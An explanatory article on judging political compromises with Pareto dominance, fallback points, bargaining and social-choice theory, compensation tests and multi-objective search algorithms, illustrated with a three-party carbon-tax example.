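# Scoring political compromises with Pareto improvements and multi-objective optimisation

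## Improvement for everyone, efficiency, and an example with three parties

A political compromise is a proposal that parties with conflicting aims might all accept. The oldest tools that economists and engineers use to judge such proposals start from an idea named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923): one outcome is better than another if at least one person prefers it and nobody is worse off. This idea raises two questions about a proposal. The first is whether everyone would do at least as well under it as with no agreement. The second is whether there is another proposal that everyone would like at least as much and someone would like more. Multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with choices serving several conflicting aims, uses the same idea to discard designs that nobody has a reason to pick.

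### The terms and the example

An *objective* is something a party wants, such as growth, lower emissions or higher rural incomes. A *party* is any person, group or organisation whose objectives the evaluation counts separately. A *rating* is a number that measures how well a proposal meets one party's objectives. The *fallback* is what happens if the parties don't reach an agreement. It is often the status quo, and bargaining theory calls it the disagreement point. A party's *gain* from a proposal is its rating of the proposal minus its rating of the fallback.

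Suppose three parties are negotiating a carbon-tax package. Party X cares about growth, Y about emissions and Z about rural incomes. Each party rates every version of the package from 0 to 100, with higher being better, and rates the fallback at 30. They are considering five proposals. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Proposal | X's rating | Y's rating | Z's rating | X's gain | Y's gain | Z's gain |
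|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 90 | 48 | 35 | +60 | +18 | +5 |
| B | 65 | 60 | 42 | +35 | +30 | +12 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 48 | +20 | +20 | +18 |
| D | 60 | 55 | 40 | +30 | +25 | +10 |
| E | 95 | 80 | 20 | +65 | +50 | −10 |

One proposal *dominates* another if it is at least as good for every party and better for at least one. A *Pareto improvement* is a proposal that dominates the fallback. An *efficient*, or Pareto optimal, proposal is one that no available alternative dominates, and the *Pareto frontier* is the set of all efficient proposals, or of their ratings. "Better" here means that the party prefers it. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an economics textbook, points out that a person can be better off in this sense without having more money. So Z's 35 for proposal A is Z's judgement of the whole package,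 and it could reflect things that income statistics don't measure.

In symbols, let $P$ be the finite set of available proposals and number the parties from 1 to $n$. Write $r_i(p)$ for party $i$'s rating of proposal $p$, and $d_i$ for its rating of the fallback. The gain is then

$$g_i(p) = r_i(p) - d_i .$$

Proposal $q$ dominates proposal $p$ when

$$r_i(q) \ge r_i(p) \text{ for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad r_j(q) > r_j(p) \text{ for at least one } j .$$

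Proposal $p$ is a Pareto improvement when $g_i(p) \ge 0$ for every party and $g_j(p) > 0$ for at least one. The Pareto frontier is

$$F = \{\, p \in P : \text{no } q \in P \text{ dominates } p \,\} .$$

*Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (Boehmer and Wittmann, 2025) gives this dominance condition for a finite set of alternatives. The letter $d$ comes from bargaining theory, which describes a negotiation using only the set of rating combinations the parties could reach together and the vector $(d_1, \dots, d_n)$ they get if talks fail. Here that vector is (30, 30, 30). A bargaining problem makes sense only if at least one reachable combination is no worse than $d$ for any party. The carbon-tax example meets this condition, since A, B, C and D all qualify.

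Engineers often minimise costs where economists maximise satisfaction, which reverses the inequalities. Some authors also use a weaker notion of efficiency, under which a proposal is inefficient only if some alternative is strictly better for every party. The results in the carbon-tax table are the same under either definition.

### Why D fails and why E fails

Proposal D gives X a gain of 30 points, Y 25 and Z 10, so all three should sign if the only alternative is no deal. But B is also available, and it dominates D because it scores higher for X (65 against 60), Y (60 against 55) and Z (42 against 40). A mediator who settles for D leaves all three parties with less than they could have had.

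Proposal E, by contrast, is efficient but not an improvement for everyone. X and Y both rate it above every other option, so any switch away from E makes both of them worse off. Z, however, falls from 30 to 20 and would rather have no deal.

E's efficiency is a weaker reason to choose it than the word suggests. If one party prefers a proposal to all others, that proposal is efficient however badly the other parties do under it, because any alternative would be worse for that party. CORE Econ gives a more extreme example. A distribution of food in which some people are more than satisfied while others starve is still Pareto efficient if all the food is eaten by people who enjoy it at least a little, because feeding the hungry would mean taking food from someone else.

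So a proposal can improve on the fallback without being efficient, and vice versa. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, states in a footnote that Pareto optimality "neither implies nor is implied by individual rationality". In bargaining theory, individual rationality means that no party ends up below its fallback, though Roth's slightly stricter version requires every party to end up strictly above it. Roth also shifts each player's scale so that the fallback is at zero, as the gain columns of the table do. On that scale, a negative value shows that a party would refuse.

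The same pattern appears with only two parties. In a game that CORE Econ uses, two farmers called Anil and Bala each choose between a careful method of pest control and a pesticide that harms the other's crop. If both take care, each gets 3. If both spray, each gets 2. If only one sprays, the sprayer gets 4 and the careful farmer gets 1. Acting out of self-interest, both spray. If that outcome, (2, 2), is the fallback, mutual care is a Pareto improvement and is also efficient. The outcome in which Anil sprays alone is efficient too, but it leaves Bala with 1 instead of 2, so, like E in the carbon-tax case, it is not a Pareto improvement on the fallback. The textbook also points out that an efficient outcome need not be a Pareto improvement on an inefficient one. For example, E is efficient and D is not, yet E does not dominate D. Only B dominates D, and this is the only one of the ten possible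 pairings of the five proposals that dominance ranks.

The two tests also depend on different facts. Efficiency depends on which alternatives are listed, so removing B would make D efficient even if no party changed its mind. Whether E is a Pareto improvement depends on the fallback, and E would pass if Z expected only 15 from a breakdown of talks.

It seems reasonable to require a compromise to pass both tests. A proposal that leaves some party below its fallback gives that party a reason to walk out, and a dominated proposal misses a gain that at least one party could have had without making any other party worse off.

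### One chooser with several aims, or several parties

"Several objectives" can mean two quite different things, and the formulas above do not show which one is in play.

Multi-objective optimisation usually assumes one decision-maker who cares about several criteria. This could be a minister who wants growth, lower emissions and higher rural incomes, in which case the three rating columns would be the minister's own scores. Boehmer and Wittmann describe the standard procedure as computing the Pareto frontier and showing it to the decision-maker, who picks an option according to taste. Dominated options are removed beforehand because the decision-maker has something strictly better to choose. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front* (2023), a survey of methods that support such decisions, allows the decision-maker to be a committee of stakeholders or a city council, and treats the stakeholders'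 interests as the objectives.

In social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, each column instead belongs to a separate party with its own preferences. Boehmer and Wittmann treat each solution as a candidate and each objective as a voter who "evaluates" candidates by how well they do on that objective. They use this mapping to apply methods from voting theory to optimisation. The mapping works because dominance is defined by the same pair of inequalities in both fields.

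The reason for caring about the result changes when the columns are parties instead of one minister's objectives. A minister who chooses E gives up 10 points on rural incomes for 65 on growth and 50 on emissions. That may be a sensible trade, because the minister values all three. When the columns are parties, Z bears the loss while X and Y get the gains. The philosopher John Rawls based a famous objection to utilitarianism on this difference. In his words, which *The Separateness of Persons Objection* reproduces, the theory extends to society "the principle of choice for one man". Utilitarians answer that a large enough benefit to some can justify a harm to others, and the dispute remains unresolved. Checking for dominance doesn't require settling it, because dominance never weighs one party's loss against another's gain. Any rule that adds up the columns assumes that gains to some can offset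 losses to others. E has the highest total of the five, 195 points, so a simple sum would choose it over Z's objection.

The fallback's role also changes, because a minister does not need to keep every criterion above its present level, whereas a party needs to improve on its own present position and can usually refuse to sign if it doesn't. Improvement on the fallback is therefore mainly a test for agreements between parties, while efficiency is useful to anyone. The operations researchers Hwang and Lin made a related point in a passage that appears in *EquiCity Game* (2023), a paper on participatory spatial design. They wrote that with several decision-makers, the task is no longer to select one individual's favourite among the undominated alternatives, and the analysis has to deal with conflicts among interest groups.

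Real negotiations often combine the two situations, because each party has several objectives of its own. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, give the example of planning drone routes, where regulators care about safety and compliance while commercial operators care about cost and flexibility. Pooling all the objectives into one list doesn't change the result of the dominance test, but it makes summary scores less informative, because the list no longer records which party each objective belongs to. Zhao and colleagues warn that such a score may fail to reveal a set of solutions that favours some parties over others. The carbon-tax table avoids this problem by giving each party a single rating for the whole package.

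Their paper also discusses a standard much more demanding than ordinary efficiency, under which a solution must be Pareto optimal from every party's own point of view at once. Such solutions are rare, and often there are none. When each party gives each proposal a single rating, a proposal meets the standard only if it is every party's favourite. In politics, parties normally have different favourites. Here, X and Y would choose E and Z would choose C, so no proposal on the list qualifies.

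### Edgeworth, Pareto and what their criterion leaves open

Both tests existed before they were named after Pareto. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), F. Y. Edgeworth imagined Robinson Crusoe bargaining with Friday over wages and labour. Most contracts picked at random could be changed to benefit both men. Those that could not form a line, which Edgeworth called the contract curve, and contracts on it are now called efficient. Only part of the curve is of practical use. It runs from the point where Friday does no better than his fallback of having no contract to the point where Crusoe does no better than his.

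In 1894 Pareto set out to prove that free competition gives society the greatest satisfaction, at first by adding up the satisfactions of individuals. According to Mornati (2013), in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, the economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that different people's satisfactions cannot be added together. Pareto reworked the argument several times. By his *Manual* of 1906, he was defining the optimum as a position from which any small change makes some people better off and others worse off, which does not require adding up their satisfactions.

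In the example, Y rates A at 48 and Z rates C at 48, but the two numbers may not stand for equal satisfaction. Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, held that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* records. Amartya Sen replied that a planner ranking social alternatives may be justified in using such comparisons, and may even need them. Neither test depends on them. If Z's scale is stretched or compressed in any way that keeps Z's order of preference, B still dominates D, and E still leaves Z below the fallback.

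Because of this caution, the Pareto criterion cannot rank the options in most of the choices that matter. Pareto set out to vindicate free competition, but he eventually conceded that pure economics could not determine whether private property or collectivism was the better route to his optimum. In the carbon-tax case, the criterion cannot rank A, B and C. All three are efficient and improve on the fallback, but each party prefers a different one. In a move from A to B, X loses 25 points, while Y gains 12 and Z gains 7. In a move from B to C, X loses another 15 and Y loses 10, while Z gains 6.

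Edgeworth described the same deadlock along the contract curve, where every step that pleases one side displeases the other. He thought that nearly all political contracts, between nations as well as between classes, had this problem and needed a principle of arbitration to resolve it. He proposed maximising the total utility of everyone concerned. Later writers have preferred other rules, such as favouring the worst-off party or maximising the product of the parties' gains, and these can give different results for A, B and C. AI drafting has made the choice of rule a practical matter, because a language model can produce any number of candidate texts, and many of them may pass both tests.

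## Deciding whose objectives count and what the fallback is

The carbon-tax table assumes three parties, one rating from each, and a fallback of 30. In a real negotiation, someone has to choose these before scoring any proposals, and the choices can determine which proposal scores best.

### Who counts as a party

When a legislature will vote on the package, the obvious groups to count are its parliamentary parties. Party leaders can say what they would accept, although their voters may disagree. On a single disputed question, such as whether to tax carbon at all, an evaluator might count only two groups, supporters and opponents. Users of the online consultation platform Polis form groups by clustering participants who vote alike on short statements. Welfare economists usually count each individual.

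Suppose Z turns out to be two organisations, a farmers' union and an association of rural towns, which give every proposal the same ratings. Counting them separately adds Z's column to the total twice. Or suppose X and Y form an alliance, which the evaluator counts as one party with the average of their ratings.

| Proposal | Total for X, Y and Z | Total with Z split in two | Total with X and Y merged |
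|---|---|---|---|
| A | 173 | 208 | 104 |
| B | 167 | 209 | 104.5 |
| C | 148 | 196 | 98 |
| D | 155 | 195 | 97.5 |
| E | 195 | 215 | 107.5 |

E keeps the highest total each time. Among the other four proposals, A wins when there are three parties, and B narrowly wins after the split or the merger, even though everyone's views stay the same. If Z consisted of three organisations, B would also overtake E, by 251 to 235. Anyone who adds up ratings therefore needs a reason for the weights. One option is to weight parties by their seats or members, in which case a split doesn't affect the totals as long as the new organisations share the old one's weight.

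None of this affects the dominance test, which gives the same results in all three cases.

The dominance test is only this stable when the people inside each party broadly agree. If the evaluator merged X with Z, their average rating of E would be 57.5. E would then count as an improvement for everyone and would dominate B, C and D, because the average hides Z's loss. Splitting a party can have the opposite effect. Suppose Z's 42 for B averages 52 from farmers and 32 from rural commuters, and its 40 for D averages 36 from farmers and 44 from commuters. The commuters prefer D, so B no longer dominates D.

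If a group's rating is the average of its members' ratings, splitting the group into smaller ones never creates a new Pareto improvement or removes a proposal from the frontier. If every voter is counted separately, a single loser is enough to stop a proposal from being an improvement for everyone, and hardly any proposal dominates another. A sensible middle course is to split a group only when its members would rank the proposals differently.

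### Which preferences count

Even when everyone agrees on the list of parties, an evaluator may doubt that everything the parties want should count. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that the Pareto principle can conflict with even a minimal respect for individual rights. His example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, once notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. The table gives each man's favourite outcome a 3 and his least favourite a 1.

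| Outcome | Prude's rating | Lewd's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 3 | 1 |
| Prude reads it | 2 | 3 |
| Lewd reads it | 1 | 2 |

Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it. Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads it.

1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude decides. He prefers nobody, so society should too.
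2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd decides. He prefers to read it, so society should rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle society should as well.

The combined social ranking places no one reading the book above Prude reading it, Prude reading it above Lewd reading it, and Lewd reading it above no one reading it. This ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society picks, it ranks another higher. If both men exercise their rights, Prude doesn't read the book and Lewd does, which is the only outcome in the table that another dominates.

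Sen's proof applies far beyond this story. It assumes that a rule for collective choice works for any set of preferences, follows unanimous preferences, and lets at least two people each decide the ranking of at least one pair of options. Suppose person 1 decides between $s$ and $t$, and person 2 between $u$ and $v$, with all four options different. Let person 1 rank them $v, s, t, u$ from best to worst, and let person 2 rank them $t, u, v, s$. Person 1's right puts $s$ above $t$, and person 2's puts $u$ above $v$. Both people prefer $t$ to $u$ and $v$ to $s$. The social ranking therefore runs in a circle again, with $s$ above $t$, $t$ above $u$, $u$ above $v$, and $v$ above $s$. If the two pairs share one option, the book example applies. If they are the same pair, the two rights conflict whenever the people disagree.

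A common reply is that preferences about other people's private lives should not count. An essay on Econlib gives the classical-liberal version, in which such preferences are "nosey". If the evaluator counts only what each man wants for himself, the only preferences left are Prude's not to read the book and Lewd's to read it. "Lewd reads it" satisfies both and dominates the other two outcomes, so the conflict disappears.

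The hard part is deciding which preferences are nosey. Some of Y's supporters may want fewer cars in the countryside because of carbon emissions, and others because they dislike how rural people live. Emissions affect everybody, so the first motive seems fair to count, while the second looks a lot like Prude's. A single rating of the whole package mixes the two motives, so an evaluator who wants to leave one out has to ask about it separately.

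In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004), the philosopher Christian List shows that a republican account of freedom runs into a version of Sen's paradox. He argues that the usual restrictions on admissible preferences, which are meant to avoid the paradox, fit that account badly. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can still arise when the theory allows people to describe the same events differently, a change that some had hoped would soften it.

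Sen did not settle on a filter. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) argued that measuring how strongly people feel would not help either, since Prude's claim to decide what he reads doesn't depend on his caring about it more than Lewd does. Someone has to judge how much priority personal liberty should have over satisfying everyone's desires, and Sen thought that judgement should take account of the trade-offs people themselves endorse. This suggests checking a compromise proposal for rights violations before looking at its ratings, since a proposal can violate rights even if every party rates it highly.

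In the same lecture, Sen warns against taking ratings at face value. He found that in a 1944 survey of Bengal, just after the famine, widows hardly ever reported being in "indifferent health", while widowers complained a great deal. He also noted that people in Indian states with good health care and schooling reported more illness than people in states with poor provision. People who have learned to expect little may rate a bad situation generously. If Z's members are like this, their rating of 30 for the fallback overstates how well they are doing.

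### What happens without a deal

The fallback is often current law, but current law may not last. If a rural fuel subsidy is about to expire, Z should compare each proposal with life after the subsidy. In other cases the parties expect a vote if talks fail, and the fallback is then a gamble. Suppose that X and Y could force a vote on E, which would pass with probability $q$, and that current law would continue if it failed. Party $i$'s fallback is then

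$$d_i = q\,r_i(E) + (1-q)\times 30 .$$

| What happens if talks fail | Fallback for X, Y and Z | Proposals at or above everyone's fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Current law continues | 30, 30, 30 | A, B, C, D |
| A rural subsidy expires | 30, 30, 15 | A, B, C, D, E |
| E has a 50% chance of passing | 62.5, 55, 25 | B |
| E has a 60% chance of passing | 69, 60, 24 | None |

Here, a difference of ten percentage points in the forecast determines whether B suits everyone or no option on the list does. The parties may also disagree about the forecast. If X puts E's chances at 70%, X prefers only A and E to walking away, whatever Z believes. X also has an obvious reason to exaggerate its chances. A gamble as the fallback also requires ratings that show how strongly each party prefers one option to another, because the calculation averages over outcomes. With current law as the fallback, it is enough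 to know which option each party prefers.

Even after choosing a fallback, an evaluator needs a separate argument that a proposal *ought* to leave everyone at least as well off as the fallback. The best-known one comes from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who in 1896 called it "a blatant injustice" to make people pay for activities that don't benefit them or even harm them. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017) reproduces the passage and describes Wicksell as a man of the left. As Johnson explains in *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2006), Wicksell wanted a voting procedure that would pay for public goods and share the tax burden fairly, and he argued that under unanimity everyone would get benefits in proportion to their taxes. He did not require complete unanimity, however. Thomas, in a profile written for a symposium on underappreciated economists, describes him as a social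 reformer who favoured qualified majorities, meaning thresholds well above one half.

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Rule of Unanimity*, treated this as a cost-minimisation problem. Let $k$ be the number of people, out of $N$, who must agree before the group acts. Each person faces an expected cost $C(k)$ from decisions that others take against their interests. This cost falls as $k$ rises and reaches zero at $k = N$, because nobody can then be outvoted. Reaching agreement has its own cost, $D(k)$, which rises with $k$. The best rule minimises $C(k) + D(k)$, and would be unanimity if reaching agreement had no cost.

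Buchanan and Tullock give the example of an oil field with many separate owners drilling into it. An owner with unusually modern equipment may welcome a joint limit on drilling but still lose out when a majority sets quotas that suit older equipment. Economists had written a great deal about the harm that private actions do to bystanders, but in Buchanan and Tullock's view they had overlooked the harm a majority does to the people it outvotes.

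In practice bargaining is slow, and a single holdout can demand large concessions. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expected people to accept less than unanimity for many decisions. Someone choosing a voting rule doesn't know which side of future votes they will be on, so they weigh their likely gains from being in the majority against their likely losses from being in the minority. For example, a party might expect many decisions like the carbon tax and expect to be in the position of X, Y and Z equally often. If two votes out of three are enough, E passes and the party gains 35 points on average. If unanimity leads to B, it gains about 26. It could reasonably vote for majority rule, knowing that it will sometimes be in Z's position.

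For Buchanan, unanimity applies to the choice of a constitution, and citizens may agree unanimously to let majorities decide ordinary matters. Some critics have overlooked this distinction. The political scientist Michael Chwe, for example, read Buchanan as wanting to give every person a veto on government action. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) argues that this reading mistakes the role of unanimity in his thought.

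A more serious objection is that unanimity protects whatever happens to exist. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, split this into two complaints. Keeping the status quo takes fewer votes than replacing it, and people who like the status quo have more power than people who don't. In their example, five voters need a two-thirds majority to change the law. If three want the change and two don't, the law stays, and it still stays if all five swap sides. Simple majority rule has no such bias. The mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only way of choosing between two options that treats both options alike, treats all voters alike, and lets one extra supporter break a tie.

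The bias matters most when the starting point is unjust. Buchanan's critics cite slavery, since on a strict reading of the unanimity rule, abolition would have needed the slaveholders' consent. The carbon-tax example has a milder form of the problem. X's rating of 30 for the fallback partly reflects its members' ability to pollute for free. Anyone who thinks they have no right to do so will not accept 30 as a neutral baseline.

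Munger and Vanberg reply that critics need some standard for telling a legitimate status quo from an illegitimate one, and that Buchanan doubted any such standard could exist apart from agreement. "Who are you and I to impose our private values", he asked a critic in 1975. Munger and Vanberg also mention a softer reading, in which unanimous consent is enough to make a change legitimate, but a change can be legitimate without it.

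The softer reading seems better. People can disagree about what justice requires in general and still be confident that slavery falls short of it. And if only agreement can make an arrangement legitimate, the legitimacy of the status quo is also in doubt, since most people never agreed to it. Wicksell partly recognised this, as he thought taxation by consent would be just only if the existing distribution of property was just. So a gain above the fallback is good evidence that a party will sign, but much weaker evidence that the result is fair. Where the starting point is in dispute, an evaluator can recalculate the gains from a baseline that the critics would accept and show both sets of numbers.

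### When someone has to lose

Most reforms leave somebody worse off. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge them without comparing people's satisfactions. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* recounts Kaldor's example, Britain's repeal in 1846 of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices high. Repeal hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. Kaldor thought an economist needed to show only that compensation was possible, and that whether the landowners should get any was a political question.

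We can't tell from the ratings alone whether E passes, because compensation is paid in money or goods. Suppose for simplicity that one rating point is worth €10 million to each party, however much money the party already has. Compared with the fallback, E is then worth €650 million more to X, €500 million more to Y and €100 million less to Z, so it passes easily. But if no one pays Z, its rating is still 20.

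The test also has a logical flaw, which Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. Suppose a country of two people, Adam and Eve, has to choose between a bread policy, which produces two loaves and one can of fuel, and a fuel policy, which produces one loaf and two cans. Adam gets the bread under either policy, and Eve gets the fuel. Both would rather have one of each than two of the same. If they could have only one item, Adam would choose a loaf and Eve a can. The ratings below, invented for illustration, fit those preferences.

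| Situation | Adam has | Eve has | Adam's rating | Eve's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread policy | 2 loaves | 1 can | 3 | 2 |
| Fuel policy | 1 loaf | 2 cans | 2 | 3 |
| Fuel policy, and Eve gives Adam a can | 1 loaf, 1 can | 1 can | 4 | 2 |
| Bread policy, and Adam gives Eve a loaf | 1 loaf | 1 loaf, 1 can | 2 | 4 |

Moving from the bread policy to the fuel policy helps Eve and hurts Adam. But Eve could then give Adam a can, which would raise him to 4, from 3 under the bread policy, and return her to the 2 she started with, so the move passes the test. Moving back helps Adam and hurts Eve. But he could then give her a loaf, which would raise her to 4, from 3 under the fuel policy, and return him to 2, so the move back passes as well. (If they could divide the goods, each winner could hand over slightly less and keep a little of the gain.) By this test, each policy is better than the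 other.

Scitovsky's remedy was to run the test in both directions and approve a change only if it passes and its reverse fails. That rules out the contradiction but creates another oddity, which Feldman explains using work by Paul Samuelson. In the example, neither policy now beats the other. But if Eve's can under the fuel policy has already been given to Adam, the fuel policy does beat the bread policy, because no division of two loaves and one can would give Adam a 4 and Eve a 2. This happens even though the transfer doesn't change the country's total goods. Samuelson concluded that a fair comparison has to cover every distribution that each policy makes possible.

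Scholars dispute how often this matters in practice. The legal scholar Richard Markovits wrote in 2008 that the paradox invalidates the test. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) quotes him and defends cost-benefit analysis by showing that reversals need special conditions. If the economy's productive capacity is fixed, they occur only with inferior goods, which people buy less of as they get richer. If capacity changes, they occur only when the old and new economies can each produce something the other can't, as in the bread and fuel example. Feldman adds that summing gains and losses in money is consistent if relative prices stay the same, as cost-benefit studies normally assume. A carbon tax fits that assumption poorly because it is meant to change relative prices.

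Other economists have objected to relying on compensation that is merely possible. Lozada (2021) shows that a change which increases the total quantity of goods passes Kaldor's version of the test even if it makes everybody worse off, because a better distribution of the larger total would have been possible. Zerbe and Scott suggest dropping the potential-compensation argument and judging whole portfolios of projects, so that people who lose from one project can gain from others. Their proposal is close to Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning about a long series of votes, but it does little for Z if the other projects never happen.

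Paying the compensation avoids the problem. If each point is worth €10 million, €100 million brings Z's rating back to its fallback level, and anything more makes E a Pareto improvement. X and Y can afford much more. If X pays €160 million and Y pays €120 million, the ratings become 79 for X, 68 for Y and 48 for Z. This version of E dominates B, C and D, but not A, because X rates A at 90.

There is no obvious right amount to pay. Curello and Jindani (2026), in *Social choice with transfers*, start from two cities that will share a power plant. One site is worth 8 to city 1 and 2 to city 2, and the other is worth 2 and 4. The first site creates more value in total, 10 against 6, but city 2 can ask for something in return for giving up its favourite. Curello and Jindani define a group's claim as the most its members could get in total if they chose the site to suit themselves. City 1's claim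 is 8, city 2's is 4, and together they can get 10. The proposed solution gives city 1

$$\frac{10 + 8 - 4}{2} = 7$$

and city 2 the remaining 3, so city 1 pays city 2 one unit. With more parties, the method is to add them one at a time, record how much each one raises the group's claim, and average over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint gain. Curello and Jindani prove that no other solution satisfies their list of conditions, which include treating all parties alike and never penalising a party because one of its options improves.

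For the carbon-tax gains, the method selects E. X alone could claim 65 points, Y 50 and Z 18. X and Y together could claim 115, X and Z 65, and Y and Z 42. All three together can get 105. Averaging over the six possible orders gives X a gain of about 61.3, Y 42.3 and Z 1.3. In money, X pays roughly €37 million and Y €77 million. Z ends up barely above the fallback, but only by luck, because the method does not guarantee any party its fallback. Z would do better under A, B, C or D, so if it has a veto it will probably hold out for more.

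Buchanan wanted the losers' actual consent as well as the payment. According to Munger and Vanberg, this was because he believed that people's preferences take shape only when they choose, and because he doubted that an outside expert could know those preferences. In his view, an economist who says that €100 million would satisfy Z has only a hypothesis, which Z can test by accepting or refusing the money.

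## Testing whether another proposal would be better for everyone

Once an evaluator has the parties' ratings, checking a list of proposals for dominance is mechanical:

1. Take a proposal $p$ from the list.
2. Compare it with every other proposal $q$. If any of them dominates $p$, go to the next proposal.
3. If none does, put $p$ on the frontier.
4. Repeat until every proposal has had its turn.

With $n$ proposals this takes at most $n(n-1)$ comparisons, which is 20 for the carbon-tax list. A thousand drafts need just under a million, which a computer can do quickly, but getting that many drafts rated takes much more work.

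The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes faster methods that sort the proposals first. If only X and Z counted, the evaluator could sort by X's rating, highest first, and keep each proposal that Z rates higher than all the earlier ones. The order is E, A, B, D, C, and Z's ratings in that order are 20, 35, 42, 40 and 48. The evaluator would drop only D, which Z rates lower than B.

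One better alternative proves that a proposal is inefficient, but passing the test shows only that nothing on the list is better. B passes among the original five proposals but fails once the list includes the version of E in which X and Y pay Z, rated 79, 68 and 48. Anyone who wants to call a proposal efficient therefore has to search for alternatives and say how they searched.

### Generating alternatives

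The table compares four common search methods. All of them need a description of the possible proposals and a way to predict how each party would rate them.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A positive weight for each party | The proposal with the highest weighted total | Efficient proposals in a dent of the frontier |
| Epsilon-constraint | One party to favour, and a minimum rating for each of the others | The best proposal for that party that respects the minimums | Parts of the frontier between the chosen minimums |
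| Chebyshev distance | An ideal point and a weight for each party | The proposal whose largest weighted shortfall from the ideal is smallest | Parts of the frontier between the chosen weights |
| NSGA-II | A starting set of proposals, and ways to alter and combine them | A whole set of proposals near the frontier | Anything the random search doesn't reach |

A weighted sum gives each proposal $p$ the score $\sum_i w_i r_i(p)$. If every weight is positive, the winner is always efficient, because a proposal that dominated it would score higher. As the earlier carbon-tax totals showed, equal weights select E and counting Z's ratings three times selects B. Counting them five times selects C, and weights of 4, 1 and 4 select A. No weights select D, so here the method finds exactly the four efficient proposals.

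That is partly luck. Suppose two parties rate three proposals at (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another, so all three are efficient. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, their scores are

$$10w, \qquad 10(1-w), \qquad 4 .$$

Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least one half, so one of the lopsided proposals always scores at least 5. The even compromise, (4, 4), always scores 4, so no weights select it. On a graph, it lies on the frontier but below the straight line between the other two points.

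Engineers have known about this problem for decades. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) credits the finding to Koski (1985) and Das and Dennis (1997). Weighted sums can reach the whole frontier if it has no dents, meaning that the possible rating combinations, together with everything worse than them, form a convex set. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states the theorem and adds that many applications don't meet this condition. There is little reason to expect a short list of political drafts to meet it either, since there is often nothing available between one draft and the next.

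Tossing a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each party 5 on average, which is better than the 4 each would get from (4, 4). Parties that would accept the coin toss, or could trade this issue for another in a package deal, therefore lose nothing if a weighted-sum search misses (4, 4). Parties that can't risk losing outright would want to know about (4, 4).

The Chebyshev method does find it. Let $z_i$ be party $i$'s rating at an ideal point, usually the best that each party could get if it had its own way. The method selects the proposal that minimises

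$$\max_i \; w_i \,\bigl(z_i - r_i(p)\bigr) .$$

The ideal point in the small example is (10, 10). With equal weights of 1, the largest shortfall is 10 for each lopsided proposal and 6 for (4, 4), so (4, 4) wins. If the weights add up to 1, (4, 4) wins whenever the first party's weight is between 0.375 and 0.625. *SURF* (2026) reports the same contrast on two standard test problems whose frontiers curve in a way that weighted sums handle poorly. With evenly spaced weights, weighted sums found only the two endpoints, while the Chebyshev method found 16 distinct points.

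A dominated proposal can have the same largest shortfall as the one that dominates it, so practitioners usually add a tiny bonus for the total of the ratings. The method also leaves out the fallback. In the carbon-tax table, where the ideal point is (95, 80, 48), E wins under equal weights with a largest shortfall of 28, against 30 for B, even though Z would refuse E. Weights and ideal points are value judgements when they decide the final choice. They matter less in a search, because the evaluator runs the method with many settings and keeps all the results.

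Minimum ratings are easier to explain to negotiators. The epsilon-constraint method maximises one party's rating subject to $r_i(p) \ge \varepsilon_i$ for each of the others. If it maximises X's rating and the minimums for Y and Z are 30, their fallback ratings, it selects A. It selects B if Z's minimum is raised to 36, and C if it is raised to 43. It never selects E, because Z's rating of E is below Z's minimum. The method also finds (4, 4) if the second party's minimum is 3.

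The same method can test a single proposal. To test D, the evaluator sets the minimums at D's own ratings, 55 for Y and 40 for Z, and maximises X's. The solver returns B, so D is inefficient. If it had returned D, no possible proposal would have dominated D, provided the same tiny bonus for the other ratings was used to break ties in X's rating. That would be a much stronger result than surviving a comparison with four rivals, as long as the solver covers every possible proposal. The number of runs needed to map the whole frontier this way grows quickly with the number of parties. With ten levels for each minimum, it takes 100 runs for three parties and 100,000 for six.

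NSGA-II, one of the best-known evolutionary algorithms, produces many proposals in one run. It starts with a population of proposals and creates new ones by combining and altering the old. It then sorts old and new together into layers. Proposals that no other proposal dominates form the first layer, those that only the first layer dominates form the second, and so on. The algorithm fills the next population layer by layer, starting with the first. If the last layer it needs is too big to fit, it keeps the proposals in that layer with the most empty space around them, so that the population spreads out.

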